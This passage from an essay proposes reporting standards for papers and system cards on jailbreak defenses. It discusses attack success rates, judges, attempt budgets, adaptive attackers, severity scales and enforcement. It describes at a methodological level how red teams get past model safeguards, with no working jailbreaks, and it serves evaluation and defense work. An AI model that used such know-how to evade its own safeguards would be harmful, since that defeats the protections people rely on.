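| 8. Scope of the claim | The models tested, and a conclusion that goes no further | A result for one old model becomes "protects language models" |

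Many of these standards come from four recent papers on measuring attacks. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, choose a judge that fits it, and report the judge's instructions, version and cutoff. They also suggest checking the judge against a small set of human labels and noting what the labelers know, because a programmer who can tell whether malicious code would run may still believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

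The right criterion also depends on the kind of harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that instructions for a dangerous activity may be useless unless they are correct, while a harassing message can do harm as it is. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. For a defense team, this means reporting them with and without the defense.

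For attacks that allow repeated tries, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* proposes plotting the share of requests that get past the defense against the number of tries. If the curve starts low but climbs steeply, the defense stops casual attackers but only delays the others. Allowing every attack the same number of tries doesn't make their budgets equal, because some attacks also use a second model to write their prompts. The paper therefore recommends counting calls to that second model separately and recording failed calls and retries. It also recommends repeating the whole experiment, because a hundred answers from one run don't show how much results vary between runs.

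When an attack has several settings, Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate for each one. They summarize the spread with a *Variant Sensitivity Measure*:

VSM = (best ASR − average ASR) ÷ best ASR

A value of 0 means every setting works equally well, and a value near 1 means the best setting works far better than most others. For the PAIR attack on Mistral 7B, the best setting had a success rate of 69% and the average across settings was 39.7%, so the measure is 0.425. A defense team that reported only the average would understate the danger, because attackers can choose the setting that works best.

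Researchers can describe the attacker's knowledge in a sentence or two. They should state whether attackers could see or change the model's internal values, system prompt and settings. If the defense is a filter, they should also state whether attackers learned each time it blocked them, since that information helps attackers adapt.

The recommendations in the four papers are about measuring attacks, so none of them deals with over-refusal. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends that companies report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts as well as how easily attackers can get past them. It also recommends a separate report for each major way a company offers a model, since some customers may get the same model with weaker safeguards. This second recommendation concerns the scope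 of a claim, because a result for a public chatbot may not hold for business customers.

### The invented abstract, rewritten

The invented abstract in the section on spin read, "our defense cuts attack success by 95% and gives robust protection". A version that meets the list needs a few more invented details, such as the judge and the number of tries:

> We tested a filter on only one model, an open one with 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests. We counted an attack as successful if it scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT, a measure that agreed with human labels 92% of the time. Static attacks, tried once, succeeded on 80 requests without the filter and 4 with it (40% to 2%). Adaptive attackers, who knew the filter's design and saw its verdicts, succeeded on the first try on 70 requests without the filter and 22 with it (35% to 11%). Within 50 tries, they succeeded on 180 without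 it and 120 with it (90% to 60%). The model refused 9 of 300 harmless requests without the filter and 27 with it (3% to 9%). The filter stopped most of these static attacks but often failed against persistent, informed attackers.

This takes 116 words. Readers can work out that the filter reduced adaptive attackers' success by 69% on the first try but by only 33% within 50 tries. The paper would give the judge's error rates with and without the filter, the full curve and the settings of each attack. The team has given up the word "robust", but it can still report its best result, the fall from 40% to 2%, which may be good enough for someone who needs to stop copied jailbreaks.

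### What existing schemes cover

According to GovAI's report, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Several organizations have published schemes that cover part of the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which dates from before the institute took its present name in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers:

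1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including any that keep attackers from reaching the model at all.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with help from outside testers or reviewers.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute also provides a template of questions and sees value in publishing the developer's reasoning, with redactions if necessary. The first step, writing down a requirement beforehand, partly serves as a primary outcome because it makes a failure easier to recognize. But the steps don't include a pass mark. In a later post, the AI Security Institute called this a key remaining challenge and asked which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk.

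STREAM is closer to CONSORT. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist and a three-page template for system cards and similar reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Version 1 covers benchmark tests for dangerous chemical or biological abilities in models. Several of its questions also apply to defenses: how many items the test had, which exact model the developer tested, whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders, and how uncertain the results are. Outsiders can use the checklist too, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with it.

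One STREAM question goes further than the eight items by covering whether developers said what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance. A defense team could publish a similar criterion before testing, such as "we will call the filter a failure if adaptive attackers succeed on more than 20% of requests within 50 tries". But version 1 of STREAM doesn't cover red teaming, so it has no questions about attempt budgets, adaptive attacks or over-refusal. It covers safeguards mainly because they can make a model look less dangerous in a test than it would be after a jailbreak, so developers should state which safeguards were active.

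*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets a performance standard rather than a reporting standard. Their organization, FAR.AI, tested models from different companies on the same 1,500 jailbreaks, of which 1,000 were chosen at random and 500 were guided by experts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse. In July 2026, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

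When testers find no universal jailbreak in a model, the leaderboard gives the minimum that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend to find one. This figure is more informative than a statement that testers found nothing, and readers can compare it between companies. The standard excludes attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because FAR.AI has left those attacks for later versions. Timm and colleagues therefore treat a failure as proof of weak safeguards but don't treat a pass as proof of strong ones.

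### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published a draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5. It grades individual jailbreaks that someone has already found. An assessor scores each one on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different hacking tasks it works on.
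- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. The assessor may not lower the final level but may raise it, for example if a narrow technique uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software.

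That rule makes it harder for a company to play down a jailbreak, but it can still choose low scores. Capability gain is probably the easiest score to dispute, because it depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

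This makes sense as a measure of danger, but not of how well a safeguard works. A company could truthfully report fewer severe jailbreaks than the year before because rival models had caught up, even if its own safeguards hadn't improved. The scale also leaves out failed attacks and blocked harmless requests. A report that "testers found no CJS-4 jailbreak" would therefore still need to state how many hours the testers spent, how many attempts they made and what access they had.

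Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism, though its September system card for Fable 5.1 already reports on "critical severity" jailbreaks. An agreed scale could have made the June dispute easier to follow, because the government and Anthropic could at least have said which of the four scores they disagreed about. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how officials instead improvised and passed on their concerns about Fable's safeguards informally.

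### The legal minimum

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The medical definition of spin doesn't depend on motive, so much spin would be legal even where the act applies.

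The act also doesn't apply to most defense papers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A company that exaggerated how well its filter blocks insults would not violate this part of the act, nor would a university team that called a defense for Llama 2 "secure". False advertising laws may apply to companies' product claims, but they weren't written with attack success rates in mind.

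Some laws require disclosure as well. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for the risks of using their own models internally and to produce reports describing their safeguards and the remaining risks. If developers included the eight items in these reports, regulators could compare companies much more easily.

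### Objections to a common list

Small teams may not be able to afford expert attackers or hundreds of human labels. But most of the list takes almost no extra work, because a team that has run a test already has the counts, the number of tries and the name of the judge. Maple and colleagues make the same argument for publishing results for every attack setting, since the team has already generated the answers. Adaptive attacks cost money, but the list covers only what a team reports, so a team that ran only static attacks can meet it by saying so and limiting its claims to those attacks. The greater danger is that reviewers will favor a competing paper that hides the same weakness, so a conference would have to apply the list to every submission.

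Companies may object that details about safeguards help attackers, but none of the eight items requires a working jailbreak or a description of how a filter decides. For more sensitive details, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It would publish a study's main findings and limitations, share detailed methods within trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities private. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

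A statement from an outside party helps only if it is specific. For example, Anthropic reported that government testers praised Fable's safeguards. The testers could have said how many attacks they tried and how many worked, without revealing any of the attacks.

Attacks also age quickly, so a result may be out of date within months. A report that gives the test date and exact model version lets readers judge how stale the result is. The UK institute's fourth step and GovAI's recommendations both require developers to reassess safeguards as new attacks appear. An old result remains useful as a baseline if the team kept its test materials. Someone who runs the old attacks and some new ones on the same defense can tell whether the defense has got worse or the attackers have got better.

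The hardest objection to answer is that authors will merely tick boxes, because experience in medicine supports it. Journals endorsed CONSORT without enforcing it, and spin still appears in the abstracts of registered trials. Similarly, adaptive attacks became routine in papers on image-recognition defenses but were often too weak to reveal a defense's flaws. An author can truthfully write "yes" beside "attacks tuned to the defense" after a weak attempt.

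Authors are less likely to mislead readers by accident when they report numbers than when they answer "yes". If the abstract must say that adaptive attackers had five tries and didn't know how the filter worked, readers can see that the test was weak. The list would expose the most common problem in the abstracts examined so far, which is that they give an accurate number without the conditions that produced it. It wouldn't make anyone run a good test, and a dishonest author could still invent results.

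### Who could enforce the list

Conferences have the most direct influence on researchers. NeurIPS already has authors fill in a checklist, so organizers could add the eight items for papers about defenses and reject abstracts that omit them. Since reviewers often miss spin, organizers should assign one person to compare each abstract with the paper's results. A large conference could also test whether the list works by applying it to a random half of the defense papers it receives. Readers who don't know which papers are in that half would then score the abstracts.

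Funders could require teams to keep every prompt, answer and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because the saved data from earlier studies wasn't detailed enough to reanalyze. With complete records, another team could apply a stricter judge to old answers without repeating the attacks.

Government bodies have started to agree on general principles. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to state a test's purpose and document their metrics, datasets and procedures. It belongs to a series with contributions from the EU, France and Singapore. This is only advice, but regulators who already receive safety reports could ask every company for the same eight items.

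A buyer, such as a bank choosing between two filters, can already ask both sellers for the eight items, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It can also hire one team to attack both filters using the same requests, judge and number of tries. It could then compare the two success rates fairly, and a seller that refused to take part would have to explain why.
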